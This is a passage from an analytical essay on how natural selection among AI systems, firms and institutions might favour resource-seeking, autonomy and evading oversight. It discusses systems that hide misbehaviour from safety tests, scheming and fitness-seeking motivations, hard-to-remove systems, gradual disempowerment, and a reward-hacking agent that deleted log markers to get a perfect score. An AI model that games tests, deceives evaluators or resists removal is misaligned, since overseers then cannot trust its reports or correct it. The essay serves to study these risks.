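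Hendrycks goes through the ways cooperation evolves and argues that each would fail between AI systems and people. Animals return favours, but AI systems would have little reason to do so once people had nothing to offer them. Animals also help relatives. Biologists expect this when $rb > c$, where $b$ is the benefit to the relative, $c$ is the cost to the helper and $r$ measures how closely related they are. An AI has far more in common with other AIs than with us, and Hendrycks notes that people eat cows even though we are much more closely related to them than to AIs. Finally, groups of cooperators can beat groups of cheats, but a group of only AIs might beat a group of AIs and people.

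The point about favours concerns a future in which people have nothing to trade. While people still pay for AI systems and decide which ones to keep, a system spreads by pleasing them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) therefore uses the same kind of reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion, that selection for usefulness makes AI systems submissive and sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear), with no desire to dominate anyone. Hendrycks also predicted sycophancy, but he expects people to lose control over what competition rewards. Sycophancy can also cause harm, and the 2026 paper blames chatbots for encouraging some users' paranoia, psychosis and suicide.

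As Boudry and Friederich recount in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), optimists used to say that AI systems would lack our desire for power because natural selection didn't make them. Hendrycks replies that nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection, since developers must choose whatever keeps them competitive. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry answers that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and who controls them, as in animal breeding.

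### Resource-seeking

Hendrycks often mentions power-seeking, self-preservation and deception together, but each trait needs its own argument. He concedes in an appendix that a selfish agent need not seek power or preserve itself. An agent that hoards resources, for example, might leave fewer successors than one that uses them to create other agents.

A system is resource-seeking if it tends to gain money, computing power, data or influence beyond what its task requires. According to the argument, an agent with more resources gets better results, so its owner runs more copies of it and other companies buy it too. Hendrycks adds that an agent might use its influence to persuade or pressure people into adopting it more widely.

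The weakest step is from "resources help" to "the system will take more than it needs". If one agent spends $100 on computing power to earn $150, and another spends $200 to earn $230, a company that selects for profit will keep the first, which makes $50 instead of $30. A company that selects only for revenue will keep the second, as will a developer who ranks agents by their test scores and ignores what they spent. The outcome depends on the selector, which is whoever or whatever decides which variants continue. Selection favours excess when the selector doesn't bear the cost or doesn't count it.

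Selection could also favour excess if agents controlled their own earnings and spent them on running more copies of themselves. The agents that reinvested the most would then outgrow equally productive rivals, as in Blume and Easley's model of firms.

### Autonomy

An autonomous system acts for long stretches without human approval of each step. The harness around a model can determine whether it waits for approval, so companies copy a way of working as much as they copy a system. In Hendrycks's story, people check an agent's work carefully at first, but after months without a correction they stop checking to save money. A company whose agent has produced good advertisements from detailed instructions for a year asks it for a new campaign without giving such instructions. Later, companies give agents bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Rivals that keep their human checks are slower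 and have higher costs, so they drop the checks or lose business.

This is the strongest of the three cases, because the reward is obvious and nobody has to be deceived. Its weak point is the cost of mistakes. A company gains by dropping a check only if

$$c > pL,$$

where $c$ is the cost of checking one action, $p$ is the probability that the check catches an error, and $L$ is the loss that the error would cause the company. Suppose that a check costs $2 and catches an error once in 1,000 actions. If an error costs $500, the check saves 50 cents on average and the company should drop it. If an error costs $50,000, the check saves $50 and the company should keep it. Competition should therefore favour autonomy in routine work well before it does so for large payments.

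Companies might still drop checks too soon for two reasons. First, $L$ includes only the losses the company itself bears, so the company has little reason to keep a check that mainly protects other people. Second, months without a correction are poor evidence about rare disasters. If an agent causes a disaster once in 10,000 actions on average, it has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through its first 1,000 actions without one.

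### Evading oversight

A system evades oversight if it tends to escape, mislead or weaken human checks, whether or not it intends to. Hendrycks imagines two systems, one easy to switch off and the other so embedded in a company's daily operations that switching it off would disrupt them. The company is more likely to get rid of the first. If the two kinds start in equal numbers, and owners retire 20 per cent of the easily removed systems and 5 per cent of the embedded ones each year, the embedded systems will make up 70 per cent of those left after five years.

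As with Alchian's travellers, this requires no copying. But the trait will keep spreading only if developers also build new systems that are hard to remove. This is the weakest step in the argument, because buyers who have had trouble removing one system may insist that the next be easier to remove.

Hendrycks also applies the argument to safety tests, arguing that developers discard systems that misbehave in a test but keep those that misbehave only when nobody is watching. He compares this to Volkswagen, which installed software that made its cars run more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road. In the following invented population of 1,000 systems, each test catches 90 per cent of those that misbehave openly and none of those that hide it.

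| | Before testing | After one test | After two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-behaved | 890 | 890 | 890 |
| Misbehave openly | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Misbehave only when unwatched | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hidden share of misbehaving systems | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| Hidden share of all systems | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Testing makes the remaining misbehaviour much harder to see, but it hardly makes hidden misbehaviour more common. Hendrycks expects the deceptive trait to become more common over time, which requires another mechanism. Systems that cheat undetected could outperform honest ones, perhaps because cheating improves their results, and so win more customers. Or, if developers retrain failing systems until they pass the tests, some might learn to hide their misbehaviour instead of giving it up, which would increase the number of deceptive variants.

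### Minds, communities, firms and institutions

Nearly twenty years before Hendrycks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied a selection argument to future minds in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines people who exist as computer programs, called uploads, and can copy themselves. To stay competitive, they outsource their arithmetic to specialised modules, then their talking, and eventually their decision-making. Those who prefer to do their own thinking gradually lose out. The result could be a rich and complex society with no conscious beings in it. In a second scenario, the workers remain conscious, but endless drudgery has replaced love, art and play.

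In Bostrom's scenarios, selection acts on ways of organising a mind. He argues that we have no good reason to trust future competition to reward what we value, but he doesn't claim to know what it will reward. His argument is easier to defend than Hendrycks's prediction, but it tells us less about what to expect. Bostrom also describes selection among countries or other powers, in which a power that protected consciousness and leisure from competition would lose ground to rivals that pursued only output. He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, could control evolution.

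Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, whether or not that direction is bad. In his historical example, the spread of farming, selection acted on communities and their practices. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming.

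Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between countries, or defences so good that a community could safely ignore its competitors. If nothing else could prevent it, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least the probability that none of the three appears. For example, if each had a 40 per cent chance of appearing given that the ones before it had not, that minimum would be $0.6^3$, or about 22 per cent. Assadi argues that anyone who dismisses the possibility must be very confident that at least one of the three will appear, though he doesn't argue for a particular figure.

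He also explains why competition might seem weak today. Many countries restrict nuclear power even though this probably puts them at an economic disadvantage, and technology changes so fast that the best practices for one period don't have time to spread before the next begins. He thinks competition could matter more if technological change slowed down. AI could strengthen selection if digital minds that copy and modify themselves evolve rapidly, or weaken it if AI systems with stable goals preserve their makers' values indefinitely.

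*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) is about firms and the trade between them. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that doesn't depend much on which agents carry out which parts of it, and Critch gives wars and economies as examples. In one of his stories, companies that automate more of their work make deals faster and trade increasingly with one another. They eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. The web gradually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need, without any single company or AI system causing the disaster.

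The story doesn't require disobedient AI. The boards of these companies might find that regular meetings with their automated chief executives slow the business down, and cancel them, while wishing every other board would keep theirs. How far competition would then displace human interests depends on how much serving them slows a company's growth. Suppose two groups of companies start out equal in size and one grows by 10 per cent a year. If the other earns the same return but spends a hundredth of that return on people's needs, it will still have about 49 per cent of the total after fifty years. If meetings with human boards cut its growth to 5 per cent a year, it will have only about 9 per cent.

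Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), extend the worry to institutions, including the economy, states and culture. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people to work and take part, and that this dependence will weaken as AI takes over those roles. They say their scenario closely matches one in earlier work by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which institutions hand control to AI because automation speeds up their internal work, and prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals are faster too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while institutions still needed people, institutions would have less reason to exclude them.

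Selection in this case acts on how institutions organise themselves. Safety tests on individual AI systems could therefore show whether Hendrycks's prediction was coming true but miss this change, because an institution could replace its staff with perfectly obedient systems.

### Selection and instrumental convergence

A different argument also predicts that AI systems will seek power. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. For example, a capable agent trying to cure a disease might work out that it can't succeed if somebody turns it off. This argument requires an agent that can plan and a goal that more power would help it reach, but it doesn't require rivals, copies or earlier generations.

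A selection argument needs a varied population, but the systems in it don't have to plan anything. For example, a program that is hard to remove can become common even if it has no concept of removal.

Hendrycks contrasts instrumental convergence with what he calls "fitness convergence". He argues that if AI systems could edit their own values, those that valued anything above their own spread would lose to those that didn't, until spreading was the main goal of all the successful ones. He also doubts the thought experiment in which an AI takes over the world to make paperclips, because such an AI would be at a disadvantage among rivals without its obsession.

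Human behaviour gives reason to doubt that fitness convergence would happen quickly. Bostrom notes that men who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as they could, but very few do. Our ancestors' environment favoured a desire for sex and a love of children, and those motives haven't caught up with modern conditions, though Bostrom thinks they eventually would if technology and society stood still. AI systems could likewise keep motives that helped earlier versions spread, without coming to value spreading itself.

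The two arguments also lead to different predictions about behaviour. An agent that has reasoned its way to seeking power should be able to do so in situations new to both it and its predecessors, and should stop when power no longer helps. If the trait spread by selection instead, it should appear in situations where it was an advantage in the past, and may persist after it stops being one. The remedies also differ, because giving an agent better goals might stop it from reasoning its way to power but wouldn't stop a competitor's agent with worse goals from winning more customers.

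Both processes could operate at once. An agent might gain resources in a way that no developer had thought of, adding to the supply of variants. Whether that behaviour became common would still depend on whether the agent's owner and the owner's rivals kept using agents that behaved that way.

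## What is copied when an AI system succeeds?

A company that continues to use a successful agent may keep the model and rewrite its instructions, or keep the instructions and switch to a newer model. Whether the agent's habits survive depends on which part produced them, so we have to identify the source of a trait before we can predict that it will spread.

Developers usually build new models out of old ones. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on new examples, so the new model starts from the old one's weights. *Distillation* trains a new model to imitate an older one's outputs, which passes on behaviour without copying the weights. An *agent template* is the reusable part of an agent, consisting of its tools, settings and system prompt (the instructions the model receives before any request). A *training recipe* is the data, network design and procedure that produce a model.

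| Candidate | What varies | What a successor inherits | Who selects | Rough length of a generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | Task, conversation so far, saved notes | Nothing, unless someone saves its notes or state | The user, or software that starts and stops copies | Minutes to days |
| Prompt or agent template | Instructions, tools, permissions | Exact text and code, which people then edit | Users and companies that copy what works | Hours to weeks |
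| Trained model | Weights | Altered weights (fine-tuning) or behaviour (distillation) | Developers, customers, people who download weights | Days for a fine-tune, months for a major release |
| Training recipe | Data, network design, what training rewards | Methods, through papers, code and staff | Research teams comparing results | Weeks to years |
| Product | Price, features, the model inside | Design, brand, customer data | Customers and regulators | Months to years |
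| Developer firm | Strategy, spending, safety rules | Routines that spin-offs and imitators take over | Investors, customers, governments | Years to decades |

A running copy normally leaves nothing behind when it stops, so a company can run millions of copies without any evolution among them. Evolution becomes possible if somebody saves what a copy has learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares populations that can only inherit behaviour with populations that also learn and pass on what they learn. Without learning, a population can take arbitrarily long to adapt to a new environment if few members start with the right behaviour. With inherited learning, the time it takes no longer depends on how many members start with that behaviour.

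In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) consider a store of notes that every running copy of a model can read and add to. The notes can then compete, and one that leads copies to write similar notes could spread without any change to the model's weights.

Templates are the easiest thing to copy. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), prompts pass from one generation to the next. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), 512 simulated users choose a model and a general direction for their assistants, and the less successful users imitate the more successful. But things that are easy to copy may still not be copied. Ye and colleagues (2026) studied EvoMap, a network where agents publish material for other agents to reuse. Of 1.5 million items from 128,000 agents, 98 per cent had never had a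 second user. Either strong selection or a large amount of material that nobody looked at could explain this.

### Drexler's objection

A model is shaped mostly during training, when an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. In *The Resource Frame*, an essay revised in January 2026, the engineer Eric Drexler bases an objection to biological thinking about AI on this process. In nature, he argues, selection acts on whole organisms. An animal that fails to keep itself alive leaves no more descendants, so animals' abilities evolved to serve survival and reproduction. In machine learning, selection acts on parameters, network designs, training procedures and data, according to how well they perform a task. The system's own persistence isn't a criterion, so Drexler doesn't expect survival drives to emerge by default.

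He adds that information spreads differently in AI development than in biological evolution. A failed organism contributes nothing to later ones, while even a useless intermediate version of a model helps gradient descent find a better direction. A good design can also pass between unrelated AI systems through a published paper, whereas bats will never acquire the wings of birds.

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, agrees that a training run isn't evolution. He treats it as development, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likewise compares it to the growth of a single organism. But Dalla Riva argues that a population of finished models can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, provided that models which do well in use are more likely to become the starting point for others.

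The two levels can reward different things. Training a language model mostly rewards predicting the next word, and a proof's validity may hardly affect how well the model does that. Developers and customers may still abandon models that produce invalid proofs. Dalla Riva also ran selection on a population of very small language models and found a weak but persistent pressure towards lower error. He thinks his theory's assumptions, which include a stable environment, are more plausible in a laboratory population like this one than in the commercial market.

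Drexler himself writes that people deploy systems according to how well they serve human purposes, which is selection on whole systems. So he and Dalla Riva disagree more about what this selection rewards than about whether it exists. On that question, Drexler's point about training objectives is weaker than it seems, because a trait can become common without anyone training for it, as in Hendrycks's example of systems that are hard to remove.

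Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* quotes Drexler in support of a stronger claim, that once a language model is deployed, how well it deceives people has no effect on its future propagation. This is true if nobody uses the model's conversations or reputation to decide what model comes next, but false if the developer trains a successor on users' ratings, because answers that mislead users into giving high ratings will then shape the successor.

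Researchers have also built systems in which whole agents reproduce. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a coding agent modifies its own code to produce a new agent, and the process repeats with agents drawn from a growing archive. A new agent enters the archive only if its code compiles and it can still edit code, since otherwise it could have no descendants. This survival requirement applies to the whole agent, but the underlying model's weights stay fixed, and people chose both the entry rule and the programming tests that measure progress. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), a similar system, an agent from one lineage serves as a reference for modifying an agent from another, which is the kind of borrowing that Drexler says biology lacks.

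Spore.fun, a platform on which AI agents issue cryptocurrency tokens and breed, comes closer to a struggle for survival. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) presents it as an experiment in evolution outside a closed simulation. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes rules under which an agent can have two "children" once its tokens reach a total valuation of $500,000, while underperforming agents die out. According to *Conversable Complexity* (2026), children inherit parts of the parent's configuration, and selection comes from markets and online attention instead of a fixed test. An agent that attracts money can therefore leave descendants even if it is not useful for anything else.

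Drexler's description fits the way developers train most models, but it doesn't fit Spore.fun. He allows for such cases in a footnote and names profit maximisation by "AI/corporate entities" as one route to self-preserving behaviour. He regards these as risks of particular design choices, and Spore.fun supports him on this point, because people had to write its breeding rules.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

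Hugging Face, a website where people publish AI models for others to download, provides a much larger record of models descending from other models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models, including any links to the models they came from. One family starts with an IBM model that has 146 descendants. Eighteen of them were made directly from the IBM model, thirteen as compressed versions and five as fine-tunes. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have descendants of their own.

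To measure resemblance, Laufer and colleagues compared the descriptive data attached to each model, such as its licence, languages and task. They counted the terms in each description and gave rare terms more weight. Two models score 1 if their weighted counts are in the same proportions, and 0 if they share no terms. Models in the same fine-tuning family resembled each other far more than randomly chosen models did. But models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent.

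If copying errors were random, siblings would match their parent better than they match each other. Suppose each child keeps each of its parent's labels with probability 0.8, independently of its siblings, and two children almost never make the same change. A child will then match its parent on 80 per cent of labels and a sibling on about 64 per cent. For siblings to match each other better than they match the parent, the people doing the fine-tuning must tend to make the same changes.

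The changes had a clear direction:

- **Licences** changed on about 15 per cent of 320,065 parent-child links. They moved from commercial or restrictive licences, such as those for the Gemma and Llama models, towards permissive licences and "copyleft" ones, which require derivatives to keep the same terms. Some of these changes may violate the parent's licence.
- **Languages** narrowed from many to one or a few, with a strong drift towards English.
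- **Documentation** became thinner. A parent's was on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30 per cent of derivative models had documentation that described itself as automatically generated.
- **Tasks** changed on 23 per cent of links, broadly from extracting features of data, through translating and generating text, to classification.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that these drifts reflect pressure from the market and from developers' habits. That may be right, but changes between parent and child models show which variants developers produce, not which ones survive. Evidence of selection would be that models with permissive licences had more descendants than otherwise similar models with restrictive ones. Thinner documentation may have a simpler explanation, because common fine-tuning software writes it automatically. The study also measured descriptions of models, not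 their weights or behaviour, so it doesn't show whether a child inherits its parent's tendency to act without asking.

### When levels conflict

A trait can spread at one level while harming the level above. The biologist Paul Rainey gives the example of cancer, in which a cell that ignores signals to stop dividing leaves more cells like itself and may kill the body it lives in. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he also describes an experiment with 60 small communities of bacteria. Each began with equal numbers of red and green cells, and the green cells grew faster. Every 48 hours the researchers picked 30 communities, founded two new ones from each, and discarded the rest. When they picked at random, every community was entirely green after 35 rounds, but when they picked the communities closest to an even mix, the mix survived.

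AI agents could face the same conflict. Suppose two products each have 100 copies running, and some of these copies tend to start extra copies of themselves and pass on their notes. In each round, the self-multiplying copies leave 20 per cent more successors than ordinary ones. But customers dislike the resulting bills, so product B, which has more self-multiplying copies, shrinks while product A grows.

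| | Self-multiplying copies before | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Product A | 10 of 100 (10%) | 18 of 153 (12%) |
| Product B | 90 of 100 (90%) | 54 of 59 (92%) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 72 of 212 (34%) |

The trait becomes more common inside each product but less common overall. An observer would predict its spread from running copies alone and its decline from products alone. The decline may not last. Once product B is gone, the trait keeps spreading inside product A, and at the same rate about half of A's copies would have it after twelve rounds. Customers can keep the trait rare only if they can switch to products with less of it, much as Rainey's colleagues had to keep choosing among communities.

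*From Firms to Computation* (2025) models agents inside firms as units that evolve in their own right. If they do, the same problem arises within firms, because an agent that wins a larger budget from its managers could spread through a company while making it less profitable.

An agent's own success can also be a poor guide to the success of its lineage. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. The newer system's designers found a mismatch between an agent's test score and its potential for further improvement, so they rate each agent by how well all its descendants perform. Selecting the highest scorer in each generation could discard the ancestor of the best later agents.

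### Could people and AI become one unit?

In biology, units that once reproduced separately have sometimes merged into a new one. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, asks when this could happen with people and AI. The combination would itself have to vary, reproduce and pass on its traits, so dependence on AI alone wouldn't be enough.

He considers three routes:

1. AI systems that don't reproduce could still change which people have the most children. Rainey puts today's large language models here. Developers retrain and update them, which he calls "persistence without descent". The combination of person and AI doesn't reproduce, so it isn't yet a new individual.
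2. AI systems could form reproducing lineages of their own and then enter lasting partnerships with people.
3. Children could inherit AI systems from their parents. This wouldn't require any change to human genes, only a dependable rule, such as an institution that gives every child an AI derived from those its parents used.

"Persistence without descent" fairly describes a company replacing one flagship model with the next. It fits open-weight models less well, because those on Hugging Face form branching families.

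The inheritance route is slow because human generations last decades. A child's AI would also have to keep enough of the parents' version through many updates for selection to act on the human and AI as a pair. Rainey's example of businesses avoids this delay. Businesses vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and decision-making in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit new staff and run a similar company. Firms would then have a reliable way to inherit another firm's behaviour, which critics found missing in Alchian's theory. Rainey expects such companies to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

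Rainey also warns that the partner that starts a merger might not end up in charge. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria that lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. People could similarly become essential but subordinate. Rainey calls his analysis speculative, and no human-AI combination yet reproduces in the way it requires.

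### Many motives fit the same record

Even if we know what people are copying, we can learn from its success what it did but not why. Mallen and Shlegeris make this precise for AI training with their *behavioral selection model*, which treats an AI's decisions as the product of many internal patterns. Each pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads to the pattern being selected. They call a pattern a "motivation" if it favours actions it predicts will bring about some result. They use the word only to help predict behaviour, without claiming that the AI has anything like human desires.

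Their example is a coding agent whose training rewards it for passing tests and for a high score from a second model that judges its work. Three very different motivations could earn the maximum reward:

- A **fitness-seeker** aims at the reward, or at being selected.
- A **schemer** aims at something that being selected would make possible, such as long-term power, and so behaves well in training as a means to that end.
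- A **kludge** is a patchwork of narrower motivations and habits that together happen to produce the rewarded behaviour.

The motivation the developer intended may do worse than all three. If some tests contain errors, an agent that only wants to write correct code will fail them, while an agent that wants to pass tests will write whatever passes.

Alchian's formula for each type's share of the survivors also applies here, with motivations in place of types of firm. The numbers below are invented.

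| Motivation | Share before selection | Chance of surviving selection | Share among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended by the developer | 50% | 0.4 | 29% |
| Fitness-seeker | 10% | 1.0 | 14% |
| Schemer | 10% | 1.0 | 14% |
| Kludge | 30% | 1.0 | 43% |

Selection makes the intended motivation less common but leaves the other three in the same proportions to one another. Predicting which of them we'll get requires knowing which ones training is likely to produce in the first place. Mallen and Shlegeris consider several clues. Simple, general motivations may be easier for a network to represent, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. Narrow habits need less reasoning, which favours kludges. A great many long-term goals would lead to scheming, which might make schemers more likely. One commenter objected that counting goals proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks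 tend to learn. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the usual reasons for expecting an AI to seek reward apply equally to several closely related goals.

Training also can't reward behavior a model never tries. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without discovering some forms of cheating that would have been rewarded, and so behave more like they did before that training.

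*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that AIs with different motivations can behave identically in training but produce radically different outcomes in deployment. It also notes that the behavioral selection model omits an important factor, the effect of an AI reflecting on its own goals.

Developers can separate some of the motivations by changing what they select on. In an "honest test", they credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that cares only about reward should accept, even though accepting gives the developers a reason to retrain it. A schemer that wants to be deployed has a reason to refuse, and so does an AI with the motivation the developers intended.

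## How do selection and deliberate design combine to change a trait?

An accurate test changes what developers select for. Developers also retrain the systems they keep or rewrite their instructions, so a successor may have more or less of a trait than its predecessor. The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, separates the effect of selection from the effect of these changes.

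### The Price equation

Suppose variant $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of a population of AI systems. It has fitness $w_i$ and trait level $z_i$, and its successors have an average trait level of $z_i'$. The population's average fitness is $\bar w$ and its average trait level is $\bar z$.

Selection changes the shares first. By the same reasoning as in Alchian's formula for survivors, variant $i$'s share becomes $q_i w_i/\bar w$. To get the next generation's average, we weight the successors' trait levels by these new shares:

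$$\bar z' = \sum_i q_i \frac{w_i}{\bar w}\, z_i'.$$

We then write $z_i'$ as $z_i + (z_i' - z_i)$ and subtract the old average:

$$\bar z' - \bar z = \underbrace{\sum_i q_i\left(\frac{w_i}{\bar w} - 1\right) z_i}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\sum_i q_i \frac{w_i}{\bar w}\,(z_i' - z_i)}_{\text{transmission}}.$$

The selection term is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. It is positive if variants with more of the trait tend to be fitter, so a trait can spread even if it does not itself make them fitter. The transmission term is the average change in the trait between systems and their successors, weighted by the systems' fitness. Retraining and redesign act through this term.

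In the following invented population, the trait is the fraction of decisions that a system takes without asking anyone.

| Variant | Share | Fitness | Trait level | Share after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.467 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.308 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.224 |

Selection alone raises the average trait level from 0.350 to about 0.379. If redesign then removes 10 per cent of the trait from every variant, the average falls to about 0.341. The two effects cancel if redesign removes about 7.5 per cent.

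That break-even rate holds for only one generation. Suppose a variant's fitness is always 1 plus 0.2 times its current trait level, and redesign removes 5 per cent of the trait each generation. The average rises for five generations, to 0.376, but by the eleventh it is below its starting point, because selection can only make variant C more common while C's own trait level keeps falling. Steady removal at any rate would eventually outweigh selection, unless developers also introduced new variants with more of the trait, as a company does when it makes each release more autonomous than the last.

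The Price equation is true of any population because it follows from arithmetic. To forecast with it, we need to know both of its terms for the current generation and for future ones.

### Removing only what developers detect

Developers can only remove what they notice. Suppose their tests detect half of each variant's trait, both halves raise fitness equally, and redesign removes 10 per cent of the detected half in each generation.

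| Average trait level | Start | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers detect all of it | 0.350 | 0.341 | 0.192 | 0.003 |
| Developers detect half: detected part | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.105 | 0.002 |
| Developers detect half: undetected part | 0.175 | 0.189 | 0.300 | 0.474 |
| Developers detect half: total | 0.350 | 0.360 | 0.405 | 0.477 |

When the developers can detect only half of variant C's trait, their measurements improve in every generation while the true average gets worse. The true average approaches 0.5, the undetected half of the trait. If the developers had removed the whole detected half at the first attempt, the population would still end up at 0.5, but more slowly.

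The undetected part spreads because it also brings in customers or resources outside the test, which the hidden misbehaviour in the earlier safety-test example did not.

### Fisher's theorem

The trait in the Price equation can be fitness itself. If successors are exactly like their predecessors, the transmission term is zero and the equation becomes

$$\bar w' - \bar w = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w}.$$

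A variance can't be negative, so average fitness never falls. This is a version of the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In the example above, with no redesign, average fitness rises from 1.070 to about 1.076.

The theorem also requires each variant's fitness to stay the same, whereas the fitness of Blume and Easley's firms changed as the winners expanded. It fails, too, if successors differ much from their predecessors. Suppose one design has fitness 1.2, but a fifth of its successors are defective and have no successors of their own. Its numbers fall by 4% per generation. A design with fitness 1.05 that loses only one successor in fifty grows by 2.9% per generation and replaces it. Biologists call a related effect "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

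### AI systems that design their successors

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) asks what happens if AI systems do the redesigning and each redesign is large. In his model, each program proposes possible successors with probabilities that depend only on how the program works. People can't change these probabilities, but they decide each program's fitness, which is the amount of computing power its descendants get. In terms of the Price equation, people control selection and the programs control transmission.

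Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. In Harris's simplest example, every program has one possible successor, which is less fit than the program it came from. The people allocating computing power have no fitter successor to choose, so average fitness can fall to zero.

A program's own fitness can also be a poor guide to how many descendants it will eventually have. Suppose program A has fitness 1.5 and its descendants all have 0.9, while program B has fitness 1.0 and its descendants all have 1.2. A's line is larger for two generations and smaller from the third onwards. Harris therefore ranks programs by the long-run growth of all their descendants, which he calls the lineage exponent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates agents by their descendants' performance for a similar reason.

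Harris proves that average fitness converges on the highest value the programs can reach if two conditions hold:

- Fitness has an upper limit.
- Every program has at least some fixed chance, $\eta$, of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which from then on produces only identical copies.

The locked copies preserve past successes. Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and $\eta$ is 5 per cent. At least 5 per cent of unlocked programs' successors become locked, so the number of unlocked programs can grow by at most a factor of 1.9 per generation. A locked program with fitness 1.95 multiplies faster, and its numbers relative to the unlocked programs grow about 13-fold in a hundred generations. The same reasoning works for any fitness just below the maximum, so nearly the whole population ends up with fitness close to the maximum.

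If the only guarantee is that each program has a chance $\eta$ of producing *some* successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness may rise and fall forever. The lower bound on its long-run geometric mean is only $\eta$ times the maximum fitness, or a twentieth of it in this example. If fitness has no upper limit, failures can make up a large part of the population even with locking, because a new program may produce so many descendants that they outnumber all the locked copies, although most of those descendants are useless.

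Developers can easily meet part of the locking condition by saving a model's weights and copying them exactly. But a locked copy's fitness must also stay constant, and an old model may lose customers as their needs change. The result therefore applies best where people allocate computing power by a fixed test.

### Capability and deception

High fitness is good for people only if they reward what they actually want. Harris considers a case in which a program's fitness is the sum of a contribution from its real capability and a contribution from deceiving the people who evaluate it:

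$$f = f_C + f_D.$$

If fitness converges on its maximum, both contributions to it must also reach their maximums, because a shortfall in either would lower the total. Selection then produces programs that are as capable and as deceptive as possible.

Besides an upper limit and locking, this result assumes that any level of capability can go with any level of deception, and that a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. It also assumes that deception adds the same amount to fitness whatever the program's capability. If programs had to divide a fixed effort between capability and deception, only total fitness would reach its maximum. For example, if an hour spent on capability added 3 units of fitness and an hour spent on deception added 2, the fittest program would spend every hour on capability. If evaluators could catch deception and withdraw resources,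 deceiving them might lower fitness instead. Harris's result is therefore a warning about rewarding deception, and he doesn't claim that all evaluation by people rewards it.

He also leaves out communication between AI systems, strategic behaviour and the merging of different programs. The last omission matters because developers already combine ideas from unrelated systems.

Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective, automated criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task, so that programs gain nothing from deceiving people. He acknowledges that programs could still exploit flaws in the test, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao describe a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-modifying coding agent. The evaluators used markers in the agents' logs to detect false reports of having used a tool, and one descendant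 got a perfect score by removing the markers. No person judged its work, but the result was still a false record of good behaviour, so automated criteria may only shift the deception from people to the test.

### Completing the task or keeping the rule

Lo and Zhao wrote that paper alongside two others that use the same basic model, all dated November 2026. One of the others, *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), concerns agents that must sometimes choose between completing a task and obeying a rule, for example when somebody asks for a confidential document. In its model, many copies of an agent face the same decision. The environment rewards the copies that complete the task in 80 per cent of generations and those that obey the rule in the other 20 per cent. Each rewarded copy leaves the same number of successors, and the others leave none.

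If every copy completes the task, all of them disappear the first time the environment rewards the rule. The Kelly criterion therefore applies to copies as it does to dollars, and the population grows fastest in the long run when the share of copies that complete the task equals the share of the time that the environment rewards completing it. Here that share is 80 per cent. Each copy then earns a reward only 68 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent if it always completed the task.

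This result depends on all the copies facing the same verdict. If each copy served a different customer, and the customers judged independently, the population would grow fastest if every copy completed the task. If the copies face a common verdict in half of all generations, the population grows fastest when 88 per cent of them complete it.

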